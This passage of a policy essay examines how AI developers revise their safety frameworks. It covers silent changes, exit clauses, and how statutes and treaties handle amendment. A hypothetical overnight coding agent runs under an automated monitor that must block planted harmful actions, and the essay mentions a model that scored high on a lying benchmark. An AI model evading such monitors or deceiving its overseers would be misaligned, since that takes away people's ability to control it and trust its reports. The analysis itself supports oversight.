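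These accounts are good evidence that some people took the promise seriously, but they don't show how many changed their plans because of it. They come mostly from a small group who follow Anthropic closely, and nobody has counted the people who took a job there or held back criticism because of the policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh also suspects the policy helped attract investors, but he couldn't confirm this.

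The timing strengthens the complaint. According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of a policy like the new one starting in January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic published a version that it still described as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The early discussion was not a decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before its release. But outsiders, who learned of the change on the day it took effect, had been planning around a promise that people at Anthropic were already thinking of replacing.

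A company isn't obliged to keep a bad rule forever just because people relied on it. If the old policy made risks worse, keeping it would have helped very few of the people who trusted it. But they could reasonably have expected notice of the change. Anthropic could have published the draft three months early, with the old commitment still in force, so that employees, critics and regulators had time to respond. No emergency prevented this, since by Anthropic's own account the situation it feared had not arisen.

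### What trade agreements teach about exits

Governments have long faced a similar problem in trade, where they promise to keep import barriers low without knowing when an industry will collapse and demand protection. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government can temporarily restore barriers if a surge in imports seriously injures a domestic industry. It must investigate first, and it must normally lift the barriers within four years. It must also try to agree on compensation with the exporting countries, which may eventually retaliate if the talks fail.

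In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled why governments would want such a clause. If an agreement has no exit, a government under severe pressure will abandon it. If governments can use an exit without penalty, they will do so whenever they face mild pressure, and the agreement will achieve little. An exit with a penalty lets a government escape in a bad year and return afterwards, so the agreement can last longer.

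The same idea works in the harder version of the game, where relaxing was always the better choice. Suppose relaxing the standard lowers a company's payoff by c. The first company to relax gets 5 − c instead of 4, so it does worse by relaxing if c is more than 1. A company whose rival has already relaxed gets 2 − c instead of 0 by relaxing too, so it does better by relaxing if c is less than 2. Setting c at 1.5 discourages a company from relaxing first but still lets it respond to a rival. Keeping the standard is then at least as good as relaxing it if the rival has at least an even chance of keeping it. If c is more than 2, a company facing a reckless rival would do better to abandon the standard, which a voluntary standard always allows.

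Anthropic's 2025 clause had a deterrent of this kind, because using it meant admitting the danger publicly and campaigning for regulation. But Anthropic could also amend the whole policy without having to show that any rival had been reckless. Demanding conditions on an exit clause can't discourage much if the company can remove the rule more easily. Anthropic did lose trust by amending the policy, but that loss came from critics' reactions afterwards, and nobody could have known in advance how large it would be.

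The comparison with trade has limits. A trading partner that loses sales notices and can retaliate, while a rival AI developer might be pleased to see a safeguard disappear. Compensation can make up for lost exports, but not for a catastrophe. An exit clause in an AI safety standard therefore needs to limit how far safeguards can fall, as well as impose a penalty for leaving.

The developer of the overnight agent could base such a clause on something it can observe. Suppose its standard requires the monitor to block 95 percent of planted harmful actions. The clause could let the developer lower that requirement to no less than 90 percent if an outside tester buys a major rival's agent and finds that it blocks fewer than 80 percent. The lower requirement would last six months, and the developer would have to publish the tester's results and pay for a second test of both agents. Any amendment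 to the standard that weakened the monitor would need the same outside finding and three months' public notice, so that the developer couldn't use amendments to avoid these terms.

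## Publishing a revision so that outsiders can see what changed

Three months' notice of an amendment does little good if readers can't tell what it changes. Few people will compare two versions of a long policy line by line, so most depend on the company's account of the revision.

### Four ways to account for a revision

A company can publish the new text without explaining the changes, announce the revision in a post, list each change in a changelog, or issue a redline, a copy of the document that marks every change from the previous version.

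Suppose the developer of the overnight agent replaces the sentence "a human oversees every action that the system takes" with a rule about automated monitoring. The same revision also drops a promise to have outside experts test the developer's products every year. The table shows how much a reader could learn from each kind of account of these changes.

| Account | What the developer publishes | What a reader can check | What the reader still can't tell |
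|---|---|---|---|
| None | The new text, in place of the old | Nothing, without a saved copy of the old text | That anything changed |
| Announcement | A post on why automated monitoring suits overnight work | The developer's reasons | That the promise of outside testing has gone |
| Itemised changelog | "Updated oversight requirements", among six entries | Whether each listed change is in the new text | Whether oversight got stricter, and whether the list is complete |
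| Redline | Both texts, with every edit marked | Every edit, including the dropped promise | Why the developer made each edit, and which ones matter |

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined nineteen revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Anthropic published redlines for five of them. Another six came with an itemised changelog, and four with an announcement. The remaining four, all by xAI, came with no account of what had changed. Signatories to the Seoul pledge promised to explain such changes publicly, and AGORA's copy lists xAI among them, so the company appears to have broken that promise.

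A company can also describe the same revision differently in two places. In March 2025, a notice on Anthropic's website, where most readers would look first, described a new commitment to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog inside Anthropic's policy added that this replaced an older promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company developed models at the current one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The article later added that the web page did not highlight the change but linked to a redline that discussed it.

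### How much change the accounts leave out

Zhu wanted to know how many important changes a reader could learn about from a company's own account. The corpus contains 43 framework files from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, along with each developer's accounts of its revisions. Five had not yet issued a second labelled version. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by the other seven.

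Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must", "may" or something in between. Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched that version for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, including 173 new commitments.

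A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose, or the consequences of a test result. Rewording that left the commitment's effect unchanged did not count.

For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog passes this test for its high-risk threshold because it records a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft only partly announced its change from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve. Its changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", does not show whether reviews became more or less frequent. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers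 and governments access to its models for testing. The next version of its framework left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this, so the change was silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. It has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

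Eight of the twelve revisions had an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent, 134 were partly announced and 140 were announced. The strict rate, which counts both silent and partly announced changes, is 252/392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30 percent.

These figures leave out xAI's four revisions because there is no account of their changes to check for omissions. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71 percent and the lenient rate about 43 percent.

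The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the commitments. If a company changes four commitments in one section and announces only one of them, 75 percent of the changes are silent, even though readers know that the section changed. The strict rate falls from 64 to 49 percent if a section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change in it. The lower rate is more useful to readers deciding which sections to reread, and the higher rate to those who rely on a particular promise.

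### Longer accounts are not more complete

The table gives the figures for the eight revisions with an account.

| Revision | Account | Words | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Changelog | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Announcement | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Changelog | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
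| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Announcement | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Changelog | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Changelog | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | Changelog | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Announcement | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite was by far the longest, but on the strict measure it omitted or only vaguely described two thirds of the changes. Google DeepMind's 358-word account did better. On the same measure, changelogs omitted or only vaguely described 61 percent of changes, compared with 70 percent for announcements, but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be chance.

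Zhu thinks the number of separate items matters more than length. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate has a correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words. This is weak support, because the first correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover. A better reason to expect lists to help is that a reader can check each entry against the text.

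Redlines are more complete than changelogs and notices almost by definition. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's small revision of April 2026, which made five material changes. The redline marks all five, while the changelog and website notice omitted one and only partly announced another. But the redline also marks editorial changes, and nothing Anthropic published gave the direction of the omitted change or the partly announced one.

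Anthropic did not publish a redline for the February rewrite, and its changelog entry only refers readers to a post. A redline would have helped less than usual, since it would have marked nearly every line. For a rewrite, readers need a table that lists each old commitment beside its replacement, or notes that it has none.

Language models made most of the judgements behind all of these figures. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for every reliability check, then settled the disputed entries personally. No other human coded anything. Because two of the eight revisions are Anthropic's own, an independent human check would be useful.

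The models agreed closely on which changes were material but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, which lowered the strict rate from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. It is therefore fairly certain that companies don't clearly announce most changes, but much less certain how many they omit altogether.

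### Whether companies hide the weakenings

Zhu counted 306 material changes across all twelve revisions, excluding new commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Those 230 include 54 changes that weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another. Excluding these from both totals lowers the share to 70 percent.

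If the 173 new commitments are included, the weakened, removed and moved ones make up just under half of all changes. Companies added commitments while loosening many existing ones. The study doesn't measure how much each commitment matters, so these counts don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Some revisions weakened a standard by removing a number. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version refers only to "historical rates", and the company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened". Stelling and colleagues argue that explicit limits on risk give outsiders a reference point for seeing later weakening. Without the number, readers will find the next change harder to notice too.

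On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. By a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but the test assumes that the changes are independent, and many come from the same document.

The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Companies therefore omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but described them more vaguely. A reader who learns that a company "adjusted" a rule has some warning, and should probably check the new wording.

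None of this shows intent. The staff who write a changelog may think in broad themes and lose track of individual commitments. Zhu thinks this explains why changes are left out but not why weakenings are left out more often, a pattern that fits better with research on how organisations present themselves to outsiders. The writers may also be more enthusiastic about the measures they have just added.

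### Edits under an old version number

Companies sometimes change a published file without changing its version label. Zhu found nine such files. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. The two material ones were both in Meta's framework, which the company first published in February 2025 and had replaced by late March. The original covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them. Meta also changed which test result would stop a release. Both files were labelled "version 1.1", so readers could not tell from the label which commitments they were reading.

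Companies can let outsiders see what changed by giving every edit a new version number and keeping the old files online. The changelog for Anthropic's separate compliance framework, for example, describes four versions, but the first three were no longer available when Zhu looked, so outsiders could not check the descriptions.

Outside trackers catch some policy changes that companies don't announce. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, logs changes to AI companies' policies on a site called Watchtower. The group noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 White House commitments from a web page, including one on sharing information about managing risks. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the company appeared to have given no notice. Readers can't tell from the deletion whether the company still considers itself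 bound, since removing a promise from a web page doesn't necessarily end it.

Trackers can also spot a reinterpretation of a rule by comparing it with what the company releases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two cases from Watchtower. In one, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks, in February 2026 without all the safeguards against misalignment that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

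The other case concerns xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. According to Zhu's corpus, xAI replaced the numerical limit in June 2026 with a general promise to judge whether risks are acceptable, and published no account of the change.

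The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so its interpretations deserve as much scrutiny as the companies' own. Readers can now check many of these interpretations because Zhu has published the corpus with a digital fingerprint of each file. Trackers can still cover only what is public, and they depend on somebody having saved the old page.

### Why reasons are not enough

Zhu proposes that companies justify each revision and also list every material change to their commitments, stating whether it strengthens or weakens them. A justification can be honest and thorough without revealing which promises changed. For example, the developer of the overnight agent could make a detailed, persuasive case for automated monitoring without mentioning that it had dropped outside tests.

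The omission would also mislead auditors, who compare what a company does with what it has promised. An auditor who had only the current text would check the agent's monitor and see no problem with the lack of outside tests. Each unannounced change becomes part of the baseline for the next audit.

Requiring reasons doesn't by itself seem to have reduced silence. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before California began requiring a published justification in January 2026, and 67 percent for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to determine the requirement's effect, but there is no sign in them that it helped.

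Companies could fairly object that such a list would be long for a rewrite with 86 material changes, though a company that can't list its changes probably hasn't given its board a list either. They could also object that the list would reveal too much, but this objection is weaker because the old and new commitments are both already public. A company could still comply badly by publishing a redline full of trivial edits with the important ones unmarked, so the list needs to give the direction of each change.

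### A change record for the overnight agent

The developer could publish a record like this for its new rule on monitoring. The test results and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old wording | "A human oversees every action that the system takes." |
| New wording | "For agents confined to a sandbox, an automated monitor checks every action before it runs. In tests, it must block at least 95 percent of planted harmful actions. For all other products, a human oversees every action that the system takes." |
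| Direction | Weaker, because no person sees a step before it runs. The minimum standard for the monitor is new. |
| Products affected | The overnight agent. The original assistant still asks for confirmation. |
| Reason | Customers want work done at night, when nobody is there to confirm each step. |
| Evidence | The monitor blocked 970 of 1,000 planted harmful actions. In 3,000 simulated nights the agent did no damage outside the sandbox, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent a night. |
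| Approver | The board, by five votes to one. The written case against the change is attached. |
| Published | 1 March 2027 |
| Effective date | 1 June 2027 |
| Next review | 1 December 2027, or before any agent works outside a sandbox |

The developer will be most tempted to be vague about whether the revision weakens or strengthens a commitment, because it can truthfully describe the new rule as more precise. It could follow Zhu's coding rule, which counts a change as weaker if it makes a commitment weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The developer should give its real reason for the change, even if that reason is commercial. If some of the evidence would help attackers, the developer can publish a summary and name who has seen the evidence it withheld.

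Anthropic already publishes much of this. In its changelog for the July 2026 revision, Anthropic explains that fully unredacted risk reports will go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The entry gives the direction of the change and the reason for it, and the redline shows the wording. The entry doesn't record who approved the change or when the company will review it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which helps readers who don't follow every version.

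The company's archive of old safety goals comes closer to a full record. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording, start date and deadline of its goal for internal testing of its safeguards. The entry records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October, and describes the comparison it used to decide. Anthropic also archives goals that it meaningfully modifies, so a reader can still find the original wording of a goal that it has made easier.

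The overnight agent's developer needs a second record for the outside tests it dropped. That record would list the new wording as "none" and the direction as "removed", and the developer would have to fill in the reason.

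## How changing a binding rule differs

The developer of the overnight agent could drop its yearly outside tests with a vote of its own board. If a statute had required the tests, the developer would have had to keep testing until it persuaded a legislature to change the statute.

The table compares a company's own framework with a statute on six points. The middle column covers a mixed form that California adopted in 2025, in which the company writes the framework and the state can fine the company for violating it.

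| | Company's own framework | Company's framework with legal penalties | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent a change needs | The company's | The company's, but it must publish and justify the change | The legislature's, or an agency's if the legislature gave it the power |
| How long a change takes | Days to months | Days to months | Usually many months |
| Whether the old rule holds meanwhile | Yes, but the company can end it on any day | The same, though breaking it first can bring a fine | Yes |
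| What leaving costs | Reputation, and perhaps staff or customers | The company can drop a promise but must keep a framework | A penalty, or withdrawal from the market |
| Whom the result binds | That company | That company | Every company in scope, including those that opposed it |
| Who can challenge it | Critics, staff and investors, rarely in court | In California, the Attorney General | Companies can contest the rule in court, and regulators can pursue those that break it |

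### How long a change takes

Anthropic published its rewritten policy on 24 February 2026 and four more versions by 8 July, about one every five weeks. This speed had benefits. The company corrected its ambiguous threshold for automated research after 37 days, and in late April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to match more closely the danger it had in mind. But the same procedure had let it drop, without any notice, its promise to pause.

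The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, even though the EU hurried. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package. The EU then split it from that package so that it could take effect before 2 August 2026, when many duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin.

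Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about the list of products that other EU safety laws already cover. The member governments gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The EU signed the text on 8 July, the day Anthropic published version 3.4 of its policy, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

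The omnibus postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months to 2 August 2028. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

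Other parts of the omnibus made the law stricter. It banned "nudification" systems, which produce intimate images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026. The AI Office also gained wider powers over companies that build products on their own general-purpose models.

Changed conditions explain both the delays and the bans. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union attributes the delays to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory bodies. It justifies the bans by citing technological and social developments since it passed the AI Act, including the widespread use of systems that make such images. The EU also promises not to reduce the level of protection, but that is hard to accept for a job applicant whom a faulty system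 rejects during the extra 16 months.

The EU weakened one AI duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Another guide with the same title as Mondaq's, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is nearly right in concluding that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

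The old deadline remained law until the omnibus took effect. Companies that prepared for it on time spent money earlier than necessary, while companies that bet on a delay saved money. If a legislature often postpones its deadlines, companies will learn to bet on delays. On the other hand, the public had eight months to read and debate the proposal.

Some legal duties can change without an amendment. A provider whose image generator could foreseeably produce banned pictures must have adequate safeguards against them, and what counts as adequate under the omnibus depends partly on the state of the art. The duty therefore becomes stricter as safeguards improve. This is a kind of reinterpretation, but regulators and courts make the final decision, not the company.

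### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Some changes of use also trigger a legal review under the AI Act. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. This is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

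Most coding assistants are not high-risk under the Act. But if the developer sold a version that monitors an electricity grid's control software and repairs faults that could endanger people, that version would probably count as high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent danger. A version that only saved the grid's engineers time would not be high-risk under the omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component.

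If the developer then let the first version make repairs overnight without an engineer's confirmation, this would weaken the human oversight that the developer had assessed. The change would probably be substantial unless the developer had planned for it in the original assessment. If a customer removed the confirmation step instead, the customer could legally become the system's provider and take on the provider's duties.

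A developer can't drop this rule when it becomes inconvenient, as it could its own rule on "material" changes. But the developer still decides first whether a change is substantial, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems it also carries out the new assessment itself. A national authority can later disagree and order the system off the market. The omnibus has delayed the duties until December 2027.

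Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This test is easy to apply but measures only training. Giving a model internet access and a memory takes almost no training, so the change from assistant to overnight agent would not come near the limit.

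### Changed circumstances in treaties and contracts

A party to a binding agreement may argue that conditions have changed so much that the agreement should no longer bind it. For treaties, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the test. A government can use a change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The change is fundamental, compared with the circumstances when the parties made the treaty.
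2. The parties did not foresee it.
3. The original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
4. The change radically transforms what they still have to do.

A government can't cite changed circumstances to escape a treaty that sets a boundary, or to escape any treaty if it caused the change by breaking its own obligations.

The International Court of Justice applied the test strictly in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build dams and locks on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its work in 1989. In 1992 it declared the treaty over, citing the end of communism, the project's falling economic value, and advances in environmental knowledge and law.

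The court accepted that politics had changed but found that the treaty's purpose did not depend closely enough on the political system to justify leaving it. It did not think the project's prospects had worsened enough to transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty had clauses that let the parties take account of it. The court wanted to allow parties to leave a treaty on these grounds only in "exceptional cases", because treaties would otherwise offer little stability.

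Hungary was therefore still bound, and so was Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the treaty. The court also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting the river on its own. It left the new terms to the two countries, telling them to negotiate in good faith about how to carry out the treaty's aims in the new conditions. Twenty years later, they had still not fully settled the matter.

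Anthropic's pause commitment was not a treaty, so none of this law applied to it. But the February rewrite would fare poorly if judged by Article 62. Anthropic had foreseen reckless rivals, since it had written clauses about them from the start. By its own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The policy, like the dam treaty, also already had a way to deal with the change.

Commercial contracts can be less strict. A hardship clause covers events that leave a contract possible to perform but make it much more expensive or much less valuable. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a widely used set of model rules for international contracts, the events must fundamentally alter the balance of the contract. The disadvantaged party must also have had no control over the events, not have accepted the risk of them, and not have been reasonably able to take them into account.

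Under those principles, the disadvantaged party asks promptly for new talks and gives its reasons. It normally keeps performing the contract during the talks, because the request alone doesn't entitle it to stop. If the talks fail within a reasonable time, either side can go to court, which may end the contract or adapt its terms. Parties who don't want a judge to rewrite their contract can limit the court to ending it.

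Such a clause would help with the defence ministry's overnight agent only if it were specific. Suppose a new kind of attack makes a reliable monitor ten times as expensive to run. The developer would call this hardship, while the ministry would reply that everyone in 2026 expected AI attacks to improve quickly. The contract could avoid this dispute by naming the event that counts as hardship, such as a tripling of the monitor's running cost, and by requiring the old monitor to stay on until the two sides agree.

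### Treaties that update without ratification

A treaty amendment usually binds only the governments that formally accept it, and acceptance can take many years. Amendments to the 1960 version of the SOLAS convention, which sets safety rules for ships, needed acceptance from two thirds of its members. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none got enough acceptances to take effect.

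The 1974 version of SOLAS reversed the default for most technical rules, so that amendments take effect unless enough governments object, which lawyers call tacit acceptance. A committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote of the SOLAS governments present and voting. It also sets a deadline for objections, normally two years away and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the member governments object, or if the objectors control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every government that did not object.

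After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the procedure to add security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004, less than nineteen months later. That is fast for a treaty, but Anthropic issued seven versions of its policy in the eighteen months to July 2026, so a treaty on AI would need a faster way to update details that depend on current models.

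Members of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notification. In September 2007, the members brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by ten years, and the change took effect the following May.

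Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, members agreed to an amendment to phase down HFCs, another group of refrigerants. It took effect in 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

An AI agreement could divide its terms in the same way. Members might vote to adjust a number, such as the share of planted harmful actions that a monitor must block. Adding a new category of risk, or extending the agreement from public products to internal research, would need fresh consent. The division works for ozone because a timetable means the same thing for every producer of a chemical. But a requirement to block 95 percent of harmful actions can mean something different under a new test, so members would also need to control the test.

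### California's law on company frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lets companies write most of the rules they must follow. It applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

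DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". The law also doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree with the justification. A company that wants to launch an overnight agent could therefore delete a promise of human oversight before launching. It would risk a fine only if it launched while the promise was still in its framework.

SB 53 lets companies publish policy changes later than some already promise to. Anthropic commits to publish a new version of its voluntary policy on or before the day it takes effect. SB 53 sets a 30-day limit, so a change could be in force for almost a month before the public heard of it. Zhu notes that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, written for the law, uses the 30-day limit.

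Unlike voluntary frameworks, the law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could apply to a voluntary policy as well as the compulsory framework, so a company could face a penalty for advertising, in either document, a monitor that it had quietly switched off.

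SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon negotiated a term that the developer couldn't honour while meeting a duty under SB 53, that duty wouldn't apply to the extent of the conflict. Renegotiating a contract can therefore reduce what the law requires of the developer.

Legislators removed a provision that would have made California's SB 53 easier to update. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the final law, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the law's computing threshold. Most of the Claude models Anthropic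 released in 2026 fell below that threshold, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

Bargaining weakened the bill in other ways before it passed. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the bill as introduced on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September. Even a public process can still leave outsiders little time to react to the final wording. The narrower text was only six days old at the committee's September hearing, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

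### New York's law changed before it took effect

New York's governor and legislature renegotiated the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it was signed. Its sponsor introduced the Senate bill in March 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and signed only after legislators agreed to amend it.

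The amending bill reached the Senate on 8 January 2026, passed it by 58 votes to one, and became law on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). That was 78 days, far less than the Digital Omnibus took, because the main parties had settled the substance in advance. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the entire original article.

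Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out the differences, which include these:

| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
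| Protection for whistleblowers | A dedicated section | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Regulator | The state's homeland security division | A new office in the financial regulator, with power to make rules |

If a company had made these changes to its own framework, critics would have called most of them a retreat. The legislature made them openly, with recorded votes, nine months before the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. That process is more accountable because voters can hold the legislators responsible, but the legislature still removed the law's ban on dangerous releases.

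The power to make rules could matter more than the lost fines. New York's new office can add reporting and publication duties without returning to the legislature, and California's agencies have no similar general power. Another bill, on the New York State Senate's website, would have the office review its rules yearly and update them to reflect new science, technical progress and incidents. New York follows California on changes to company frameworks. According to PolicyRisk's summary, companies must review their frameworks yearly and post and explain material changes within 30 days.

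The federal government could still override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March, the White House was also urging Congress to override such laws. Cooley advised that the state laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts, so companies should keep preparing.

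### The EU code as a way to show compliance

The EU's AI Act sets binding general duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes detailed measures that satisfy them. For companies that sign the code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it.

Signing the code therefore changes how a company proves compliance, but not what the law requires. If the developer of the overnight agent stopped following the code's rules on risk assessment, the Commission would still have to show that the developer had breached the Act before fining it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, or about 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it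 sets a fine.

The general duty to assess and reduce serious risks stays in place when the code changes, even for a company that rejects the updated version, as the re-signing procedure allows. The code is meant to be temporary, and under the Act companies can rely on it only until a formal European technical standard replaces it. Complying with that standard would give them a stronger legal presumption that they had met their duties.

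### Does enforcement lead companies to promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. California's law allows this because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, it prescribes no particular standards. A short, vague framework could be safer for a company than a long, precise one.

Some of the evidence fits this prediction. OpenAI keeps its more ambitious practices out of the framework it wrote for regulators. Anthropic did much the same in December 2025, a month before California's penalties began. It dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. In June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on lying with a general promise.

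The case that the law caused these changes is still weak. Anthropic's separate compliance document had already made its voluntary policy somewhat less exposed to penalties, so legal risk gave it less reason to weaken the policy. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, and GovAI thought that argument largely sound. The fines are also small. A covered company has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. The company would probably worry more about a lawsuit's publicity and the internal documents that might come out in court.

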